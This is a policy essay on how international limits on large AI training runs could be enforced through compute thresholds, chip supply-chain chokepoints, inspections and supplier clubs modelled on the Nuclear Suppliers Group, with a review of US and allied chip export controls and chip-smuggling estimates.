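# Minimal Global Coordination for Enforcing AI Limits Among Many Jurisdictions

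## What AI limits are and what enforcing them involves

An AI limit is a rule that forbids or restricts some kinds of AI development, most often the training of very large models. Supporters of limits fear that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because their developers lose control of them or because someone uses them as weapons. Some governments already impose duties on developers of large models, but no international agreement caps what anyone may train. A limit in one country alone would achieve little, because development could continue elsewhere and a finished model is a file that can be copied across any border.

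Most proposals therefore take the form of a treaty, and a treaty needs a way to deal with jurisdictions that break the limit or ignore it. (A jurisdiction is a territory with its own power to make and enforce law, usually a state.) The proposed approaches differ mainly in how much authority states would have to share. They range from a few chip-making countries coordinating their export licences to an international body running all advanced AI development.

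### Why most limits count computation

A limit has to refer to something that outsiders can check. Ideally that would be what a model can do, but the techniques for looking inside models are too weak for one party to prove a model's capabilities to another, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for counting compute, the computing hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI. Data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients, are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to supply and inspectors can count. Very few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them and enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

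The basic unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Because chips differ, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts other chips by comparing their top speeds at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format common in AI. The conversion is rough because two chips with the same top speed can perform differently on real work.

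Suppose an H100 runs at a round 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a training run achieves 40% of that speed. Then 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 1,000 would take the same time to perform 10²⁴.

Most limits include a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which an agreement monitors or prohibits an activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Four give numerical thresholds: a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

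| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors training runs above | Licenses or monitors computing clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

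The bans differ by a factor of a thousand, which matters a good deal for enforcement. In early 2024, three or four existing models, including GPT-4, already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore forbid runs smaller than those several companies had already completed, while a ban at 10²⁷ would leave all of those runs legal.

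Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, as Heim and colleagues point out, and a threshold low enough to cover a specialised model like it would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. This matters less if the danger comes from whoever has the most capable system, because the largest training runs remain the ones to watch as long as extra compute keeps improving capability. It matters more if any system above a fixed level of ability is dangerous, because more actors can reach that level every year and the threshold has to keep falling. Proposals for a ban are mostly based on fear of this second kind of danger, which is harder to enforce against.

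### Four kinds of defection

Defection means breaking a limit as a party to the agreement (a state that has joined it), ignoring the limit as a non-party, or leaving the agreement in order to exceed the limit. All three have happened under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Most people think first of a party that cheats in secret, and enforcement then depends on detection. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and admitted inspectors to its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. The AI equivalent would be a hidden data centre, or a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary work at a declared one.

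When a state outside an agreement openly develops a banned technology, other states have no trouble detecting it. India, for example, never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Because such a state has no treaty obligation to stop or to admit inspectors, others can only respond by withholding supplies, imposing penalties or, at the extreme, using force.

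Withdrawal lies somewhere between the two. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon in October 2006. A state that left an AI agreement would keep every chip it had bought while a member in good standing, and could use them for the forbidden task as soon as the inspectors left.

The last kind of defector can be a firm or a group of researchers that moves to a permissive jurisdiction. A firm can also do this without moving its staff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity abroad to get around controls that depend on where chips are. For now, concentrated ownership of compute limits this option. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so much of the capacity that such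 a developer might rent belongs to firms the US government can regulate. Export licensing does not stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad, though they still need chips when they get there.

### Who makes AI chips

The supply chain matters because it contains chokepoints, steps that only a few firms or countries can perform. Whoever controls one can deny chips to a defector without entering its territory.

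Chip design is the step with the most companies. Epoch AI attributes the large majority of AI computing capacity to five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google relies on Broadcom as a design partner, and Amazon relies on firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Designs are also harder to withhold than machines because they are files.

Lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon, is the narrowest chokepoint in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which the most advanced chips require. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026) in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML also holds 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and can still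 produce chips at the 7-nanometre generation. China has bought many DUV machines but no EUV ones, and is trying to build both. It began mass production of its own immersion DUV machines in July, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML, and adds that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but has yet to produce a chip. Using ASML's history as a guide, Low and colleagues forecast large-scale commercial use of Chinese machines in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. These dates are only starting points for a forecast because they are extrapolated from a single company.

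Fabrication turns silicon wafers into processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does about 90% of advanced fabrication. Chinese plants have reached 7 nanometres, where TSMC began production in 2018. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data at high speed. Three firms supply it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. The Chinese firm CXMT may become a fourth. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), CXMT planned in late October to start making HBM3E, an advanced version, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that a month later no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume, and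 that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

Packaging joins processor and memory on one base. TSMC's method, CoWoS, dominates, and in July Koopmanschap and Barten saw no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Packaging is becoming slightly less of a chokepoint, however. *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google's chips will use a rival method from Intel, and the market researcher TrendForce says Intel is preparing an improved version for customers in 2027. Because Intel is an American company, this gives chip designers a second supplier without adding a government whose consent an agreement would need.

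The firms at the four manufacturing chokepoints have their headquarters in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. This concentration is the main reason to think that a small group of countries could enforce a limit on many. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a cap on advanced fabrication would also affect ordinary electronics. Epoch AI finds that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, computers and networking equipment.

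### Three tasks of enforcement

Controls on new chips do not cover the roughly 20 million that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime, and they derive three tasks from it.

One part of enforcing AI limits is controlling new chips. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would by default refuse transfers to anywhere else, and any factory that inspectors could not track would stop production.

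Another task is to find the chips that already exist. States would declare most of them when they joined. The rest is hidden capacity, meaning above-threshold computing hardware that inspectors do not know about. If control over new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden capacity only once, when a state joins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterwards.

The remaining task is to stop controlled chips from doing forbidden work. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the facilities, and instruments would measure power use and network traffic. Checkers would also rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If doubt remained, the operator would switch the chips off and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

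Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the search for hidden capacity would fail first as thresholds fall, because facilities much smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents look like ordinary buildings. They also find that the eight proposals focus more on chips already under control than on the other two tasks. Their analysis is purely technical and ends when inspectors detect a violation. It does not address how states should respond or whether the prospect of a response would deter anyone. Much of the regime also depends on the host's cooperation. Against a non-party, states could rely only on control over new chips and whatever satellites and spies can find.

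### Six enforcement powers

What states may do to carry out these tasks, and to respond when they fail, comes down to six powers.

| Power | What it lets the enforcer do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Require developers or states to declare chips and training runs | A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Inspection | Enter sites and check declarations | International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear plants |
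| Supply denial | Withhold chips, chipmaking machines or rented compute | The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019 |
| Economic penalties | Impose costs through trade or finance | The European Union banned imports of Iranian oil in 2012 |
| Forcible disablement | Destroy or shut down equipment against the owner's will | Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 |
| Central operation | Reserve the restricted activity for an international body | The Baruch Plan of 1946, which never took effect, would have done so for dangerous atomic work |

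The rows are only roughly in order of severity. A country can refuse to sell a machine without entering the buyer's territory, so supply denial may need less consent than inspection does. Some measures also fit in two rows. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine include kill-switches, which would let someone disable chips remotely. Using a kill-switch is a term of the agreement if the state accepted the switch on joining, but it is closer to sabotage if the switch was hidden in an imported chip.

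### Centralisation, intrusiveness and the power to change the rules

Enforcement of AI limits can vary in both centralisation and intrusiveness, which people who worry about "world government" often confuse. Centralisation is how far one international body, rather than separate states, holds the enforcement powers. Intrusiveness is how deeply enforcement reaches into the affairs of states, firms and people, whoever carries it out.

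An enforcement system can be intrusive without being centralized. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors kept a permanent post at the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This was very intrusive, but no international agency took part. An international registry of AI chips, one of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss, would be centralized but not very intrusive if it only recorded who owned which chips, because the central body would learn little and could not compel anyone.

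How intrusive enforcement is depends more on the height of the threshold than on the choice of institution. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, according to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts. Inspectors can leave universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses alone if the threshold is 10 megawatts, but not if it is 100 kilowatts, even if they all work for national governments.

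A regime also needs a rule for who may change its thresholds. Thresholds go out of date quickly, and Heim and colleagues want any regime to include regular reviews. If every party must consent to a change, one state can block it while algorithms improve and the limit stops covering what it was meant to cover. If a committee can change the threshold by majority vote, the limit can keep pace, but the committee can also bring thousands of new facilities under inspection without asking their governments. A body with modest powers that can freely change the threshold may end up mattering more than a stronger body that cannot change it.

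### Two tests of deterrence

The first test asks whether a state would choose to cheat. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of *G* if nobody notices and a loss of *L* if somebody does, both compared with simply complying, and that the chance of detection is *p*. On average, cheating then yields (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, the chance has to exceed 10/40, or 25%.

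Even weak inspections can reach that figure if the cheating takes months. A 5% chance of detection each month, independent of other months, gives a 26% chance over six months. But *p* is the chance that others both notice the violation and act on it. If they notice half of violations and act on 40% of those, *p* is only 20%, which is too low to deter cheating.

The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating loses the gain it sought, *G*. If the state is penalized but continues the project, it keeps *G*, and deterrence requires *p* > *G*/*L*, or 33% with the same numbers. For a non-party that develops AI openly, *p* is already 100%, so penalties alone deter it only if *L* exceeds *G*.

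Nobody knows what *G* is for advanced AI, and what matters is the estimate made by the government tempted to break the limits. A government that expected the first superintelligent system to settle the balance of power might put *G* at 1,000. With *L* still at 30, the chance of detection would have to be 97%, which no inspectorate could promise.

The second test concerns time. Breakout time is the time that a defector needs to get from the first violation to the forbidden result. Enforcement can prevent that result only if

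time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

A state with 10,000 H100s needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If power meters reveal the run after one day, governments take two weeks to agree and the shutdown takes two days, the run is stopped on time, after 17 days. If the run is only discovered at a quarterly inspection, that may be two months after it ends. With 100,000 H100s, the run takes only three days, so even the 17-day response is too slow. Real projects also need experiments and preparation, which give others more time in which they might notice, but a withdrawing state could have done much of that work legally beforehand.

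Supply denial does little within such a period because it stops future deliveries but leaves installed chips running. A response after the run has finished faces a worse problem, since the defector may already have copied the model to other sites, and destroying the data centre that trained it would not remove the copies.

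## The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model

A club of suppliers is the most minimal design for enforcing an AI limit, and its closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's 48 member governments agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, but it has no treaty, inspectors, secretariat or budget. Of the six enforcement powers, it relies only on supply denial, which each government exercises separately.

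India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had produced the plutonium in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. In 1975, seven suppliers began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The Zangger Committee already coordinated exports among parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but France was not yet a party. Reitmann (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the new group aimed to commit suppliers like France as well.

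In January 1978, governments on both sides of the Cold War sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similar letters about the new nuclear export rules. The agency published the letters in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). Agreement was probably easier because the rules restricted what other countries could buy and did not limit the American or Soviet arsenals.

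### How licensing works

The group has two sets of guidelines, each with a control list. Part 1 covers goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, which ordinary industry also buys. The group added Part 2 only in 1992. It had been inactive since 1978, and in the meantime Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use equipment and used it to make goods on the Part 1 list.

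A firm that wants to export a listed pump applies to its own government for a licence. Officials consider whether the pump suits the declared purpose and whether the buyer might divert it. Members notify each other of refusals, and if one has already refused to sell the same item to the same buyer, the officials must consult that member before they approve the sale. Without these notices, a buyer could go from one country to the next until one approved the sale.

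A member can still approve a sale that another member has refused, though. The group never decides on a licence collectively, and Reitmann notes that nobody verifies whether members apply the guidelines accurately. A member that sells anyway faces little more than complaints. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 of 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

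Refusal notices also depend on members trusting each other with sensitive information. Reitmann reports that members now share less of it because of geopolitical tensions, and that they have never agreed to give the IAEA their data on refused sales. The group has nevertheless survived several crises between its members. In a statement by its Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Russia still describes its export controls as founded on the group's principles.

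All changes to the guidelines and lists need consensus. Technical updates come every year, but a government may wait to apply them until the IAEA publishes the consolidated lists every three years, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). Changes of principle take longer. The United States pressed for stricter conditions on enrichment technology for about a decade before the group adopted them in 2011. In 2009 the G8 countries, impatient with the delay, announced that they would apply the draft rules nationally, which shows that a few large suppliers can act before the whole group agrees. Consensus also allows one member to block changes. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar club for conventional arms and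 dual-use technology.

### Inspection as a condition of sale

The group cannot monitor how buyers use their purchases, so it relies on the IAEA to do so. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell Part 1 goods to a state without nuclear weapons only if the state accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Safeguards are the accounts, instruments and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The buyer must also promise not to use the goods for explosives, to protect them against theft and to attach the same conditions to any resale.

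This arrangement gives a very loosely organised group much more influence. Suppliers only have to agree on a condition, because the IAEA, which has 178 member states, checks whether buyers meet it. Buyers can meet the condition, so most have no reason to look for another source. Almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards, according to the group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

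The group's controls therefore depend on the quality of IAEA inspections. Iraq was able to work on a bomb while under safeguards because inspectors visited only declared sites. In response, the IAEA drew up the 1997 Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and take environmental samples over wide areas. The group's 2011 rules made this protocol a normal condition for buying technology for enrichment or reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel).

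### Exceptions for favoured customers

The requirement of full safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade, because India had nuclear weapons and would not open all its facilities to inspectors. In 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a chronology by an American non-proliferation organisation, records that Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted most before giving way. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, allow inspections of the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and follow the group's export rules.

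India regained access to the nuclear market 34 years after the test that prompted the group's creation, and it kept its weapons, though more of its reactors came under inspection. Such an exception is also hard to undo, because the group decides by consensus and any one member can block a repeal.

China sold reactors to Pakistan without a formal exemption. When it joined the group in 2004, it invoked a clause that protects supply agreements older than the 1992 safeguards rule. Other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply agreement. Plans for two more reactors were well known by 2010 but were not on the agenda of that year's annual meeting. In 2013 the United States and India protested another pair. China still built reactors at Chashma and Karachi. The IAEA inspects these reactors, so the breach concerned Pakistan's other facilities, which the agency still cannot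 inspect.

The United States, which campaigned for the 2011 rules, made the latest exception. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that opens a path to Saudi enrichment of uranium up to 20% and does not require the Additional Protocol. A separate safeguards agreement would give the IAEA extra access only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The Trump administration considers this an adequate substitute, but the Arms Control Association (2026) considers it insufficient and inconsistent with the group's guidelines. Whether it violates the guidelines is debatable, because they accept other safeguards approved by the IAEA's board while a protocol is pending, and the Saudi arrangement also needs the board's approval. The group had reviewed its arrangements for enrichment technology two years before the agreement and left them unchanged, according to *Statement by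 Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026).

In all three cases a major power wanted something from the buyer, such as an alliance or a contract. The exemption for India needed consensus, so any member could have blocked it, but even the most reluctant governments gave way. The Chinese sales and the American agreement with Saudi Arabia needed no decision by the group, so the other members could only object.

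### Suppliers outside the club

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan, which bought much of what it needed from European firms, often as parts that no export control list yet covered. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for the Libyan order that were shipped through Dubai, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group.

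Intelligence agencies uncovered the network, and Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003. In spring 2004 the UN Security Council obliged all states to adopt export controls, and the group added a "catch-all" rule requiring governments to control even unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapon. These measures addressed real gaps, but a group of supplier governments still depends on what happens in ports and workshops in other countries. Reitmann makes the same point about countries that have no nuclear industry but produce dual-use goods or handle other countries' shipping.

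Other states made the controlled goods themselves. After the United States cut off its supplies of enriched uranium, Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges in secret in the same period. Iraq revived an enrichment method that used large magnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the Second World War, and the parts for it attracted little attention from export officials. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) studied the development of centrifuges in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may now be able to build them without much outside help.

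### Delay and prevention

Most statistical studies measure what happens when states receive nuclear help, which is only indirect evidence about the effect of refusing it. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as an enrichment plant or a bomb design. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found a similar pattern for ordinary civilian cooperation, especially among states that faced military threats. Both results may arise partly because governments that want a bomb seek help. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) disputes the link with civilian power, arguing that a nuclear energy programme adds technical ability but also makes a secret weapons project easier to notice and leaves the state more exposed to sanctions.

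The timing of weapons projects is consistent with supply controls having delayed them. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) counted seven states that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Supply controls became stricter over the same period, but Hymans blames the slower, less successful projects mainly on political leaders who managed their scientists badly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and American pressure also discouraged many governments.

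I would therefore put the effect of the controls at some years of delay for a determined state, with no assurance of prevention. →

A delay helps if the state changes its mind in the meantime, as Argentina, Brazil and Libya did, or if others use the time to negotiate.

### Why chips look easier to control

The nuclear record suggests that a supplier club works only if there are few suppliers and all of them belong. A refused buyer must also be unable to make the product, or a substitute, within the time that matters. Members must lose little by refusing sales, and somebody must be able to check what approved buyers do with their purchases.

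AI chips have unusually few suppliers, which favors controls coordinated among suppliers. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield builds on this to propose a Secure Chips Agreement, which would make access to advanced chips conditional on compliance with international safeguards.

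The number of suppliers matters because a buyer needs only one willing seller. If each supplier independently has a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all *n* refuse is 0.95ⁿ, which is 86% for three suppliers, 74% for six and 5% for 59. Refusal notices improve these odds by making the decisions less independent.

A finished chip, however, may pass through server makers, distributors and data-centre operators in many countries, and any of them can resell it, much as Khan's middlemen did with centrifuge parts. The small number of manufacturers is a better defence against a state that wants its own chip industry than against resale, because that state has to buy every chokepoint supplier's product or make a substitute.

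### What does not transfer

The group's guidelines govern sales to other countries but do not restrict what a nuclear-armed member does with its own centrifuges. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a chip club that only controlled exports would leave the largest developers free to exceed the limit. Domestic law or a treaty would have to bind them. Without that, other countries would have good reason to see the club as a way of protecting its members' lead. Belfield expects a chip agreement to face the same complaint of unfairness as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

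Chips also have a huge civilian market. The Nuclear Suppliers Group considers how many suppliers exist and how much non-nuclear use an item has before listing it as dual-use. Belfield replies that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips, so controls could exempt most electronics. But nearly all buyers of those chips have lawful purposes, and no technical specification separates permitted from forbidden uses, because the same chip can train a permitted model or, together with thousands of others, a forbidden one. A suppliers' club would need to know how many chips a buyer has and what the buyer uses them for, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to check this.

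Refusing exports would also cost chip suppliers more than it costs nuclear suppliers. Reitmann reports that the European Union refused 0.04% of its exports in 2022 under export controls of all kinds. Nuclear suppliers can afford restraint on that scale, but a similar group for chips might have to ask firms to give up sales of their main product to an entire large economy.

Suppliers keep some influence over a reactor for decades because it needs fuel and spare parts, but they have less over chips already sold, which need only electricity and maintenance. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make them obsolete, which is true for a company that wants to stay at the frontier but much less true when a limit is set at a fixed threshold. If they still work, 10,000 H100s that can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days today will be able to do the same in five years,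 and better algorithms will by then get more out of the same run.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions apply to transfers of goods or technology, so they would cover almost no cloud rental, in which a customer uses chips abroad without receiving them or their designs. A similar group for chips would have to cover data-centre operators, including those in countries that make no chips. Rental is easier to control than exports in one respect, because an operator can cut off a customer at once, while an exporter cannot recall a chip.

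Finally, China is a major buyer and is also building its own chip industry. In 2024 Belfield judged that China was years if not decades away from self-sufficiency, which fits the lithography forecasts by Low and colleagues. But China could reach a fixed threshold sooner by using more chips of an older type, just as Iraq turned to an older enrichment method.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has dealt with new suppliers by admitting them, as it did with Argentina in 1994, Brazil in 1996 and China in 2004. This kept them from selling without rules, but each new member also gained a veto, which China has used to keep India out. A chip club could likewise admit China before it becomes a large exporter. China would then have to help enforce a limit that the other members had enforced partly against it, and would have little reason to do so unless the limit also bound the United States.

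## Agreements among the countries that make AI chips

The countries that make AI chips already restrict who may buy them. These restrictions are meant to keep China's AI industry behind America's, not to enforce a limit on AI, but they are the best available evidence of how well an agreement among these countries to enforce one would work.

### The controls of October 2022 and the allies

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone in China. It also restricted chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced chip factories there. Earlier rules had stopped sales only to buyers with open ties to the Chinese military, and the military could get the same chips through shell companies, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

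Nvidia responded by selling China slightly slower chips that fell just outside the controls. The United States extended the controls to these chips a year later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on H800s, one type of these slower chips.

Dutch and Japanese firms also make chipmaking machines that China needs. Their governments announced matching controls in March 2023, which took effect in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile machines. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, and most of the imports came from these two countries. A group enforcing an AI limit would face a similar rush unless its members all acted at once.

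The allies relied on national law because the existing export control groups were too slow. Adding an item to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement can take three years, and its founding document rules out controls directed at a particular state. CSIS finds that the allies can list chips and machines on their own but have less power than the United States over particular buyers and over what their citizens do abroad. The table shows the situation in early 2025.

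| Government | Listed goods | Particular buyers | Services and know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own list, which can also cover foreign goods made with American technology | Entity List of firms that need a licence | Americans need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China |
| Netherlands | EU law lets member states list goods for reasons of public security | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
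| Japan | A trade law of 1949, applied in 2023 to 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Can list goods itself | Narrower than the US Entity List | A law on industrial technology has stopped some transfers to China |
| Taiwan | Can list goods itself, partly for China as a whole | Narrower than the US Entity List | Separate rules restrict help to Chinese chipmakers |

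The United States claims authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and it includes chips made with American machines, as practically all chips are. In December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms sell from South Korea, though the country might be exempted if it adopted equivalent rules. No ally has an equivalent power over goods made abroad. When Japan tightened licensing in 2019 for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, beyond the reach of Japan's controls.

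One government can therefore use its own law in place of some of its allies' consent, so fewer governments have to agree. But the factories are still abroad, and the United States needs local authorities to investigate evasion there.

### American policy since January 2025

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments that aligned their export controls and technology security with the United States could double their chip allowance, to as many as 100,000 of the advanced processors of the time. The system resembled a club with membership terms, but the United States alone set those terms.

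The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. Officials drafted another worldwide licensing rule in March 2026, but the rule the government issued in November is narrower.

The United States allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, in return for 25% of the proceeds. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the legal basis of this charge debatable. It also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that the accompanying cap on volume would permit sales equivalent to 900,000 H200s. Sales ended well before reaching that cap. Deccan Chronicle's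 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the third quarter of 2026 and has since stopped shipping them.

The November rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule and adds two controls. Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the government considers likely points of diversion to China, now requires a licence. Data centres anywhere also need a licence if they use such chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Those that already do so have 90 days to get one.

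The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The treaty proposals by Miotti and Aguirre would license computing clusters above thresholds of 100 and 1,000 H100s, and the rule's threshold falls between the two. One government has begun to regulate rented compute at the scale that Miotti and Aguirre consider necessary, although only for some customers.

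The United States has also founded a broader group, Pax Silica, which had eleven signatories in December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that it has since grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* consists of statements of intent about investment, supply chains and fair competition. It recognises the importance of cooperation in enforcing national rules on sensitive technology but does not mention limits on AI development.

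Ten members went a little further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. It sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Japan and South Korea signed, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not. Bean supports Pax Silica but finds few tangible results so far. One result, a pilot project for ports and customs in Panama, could eventually help officials track chips in transit.

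### How many chips reach China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

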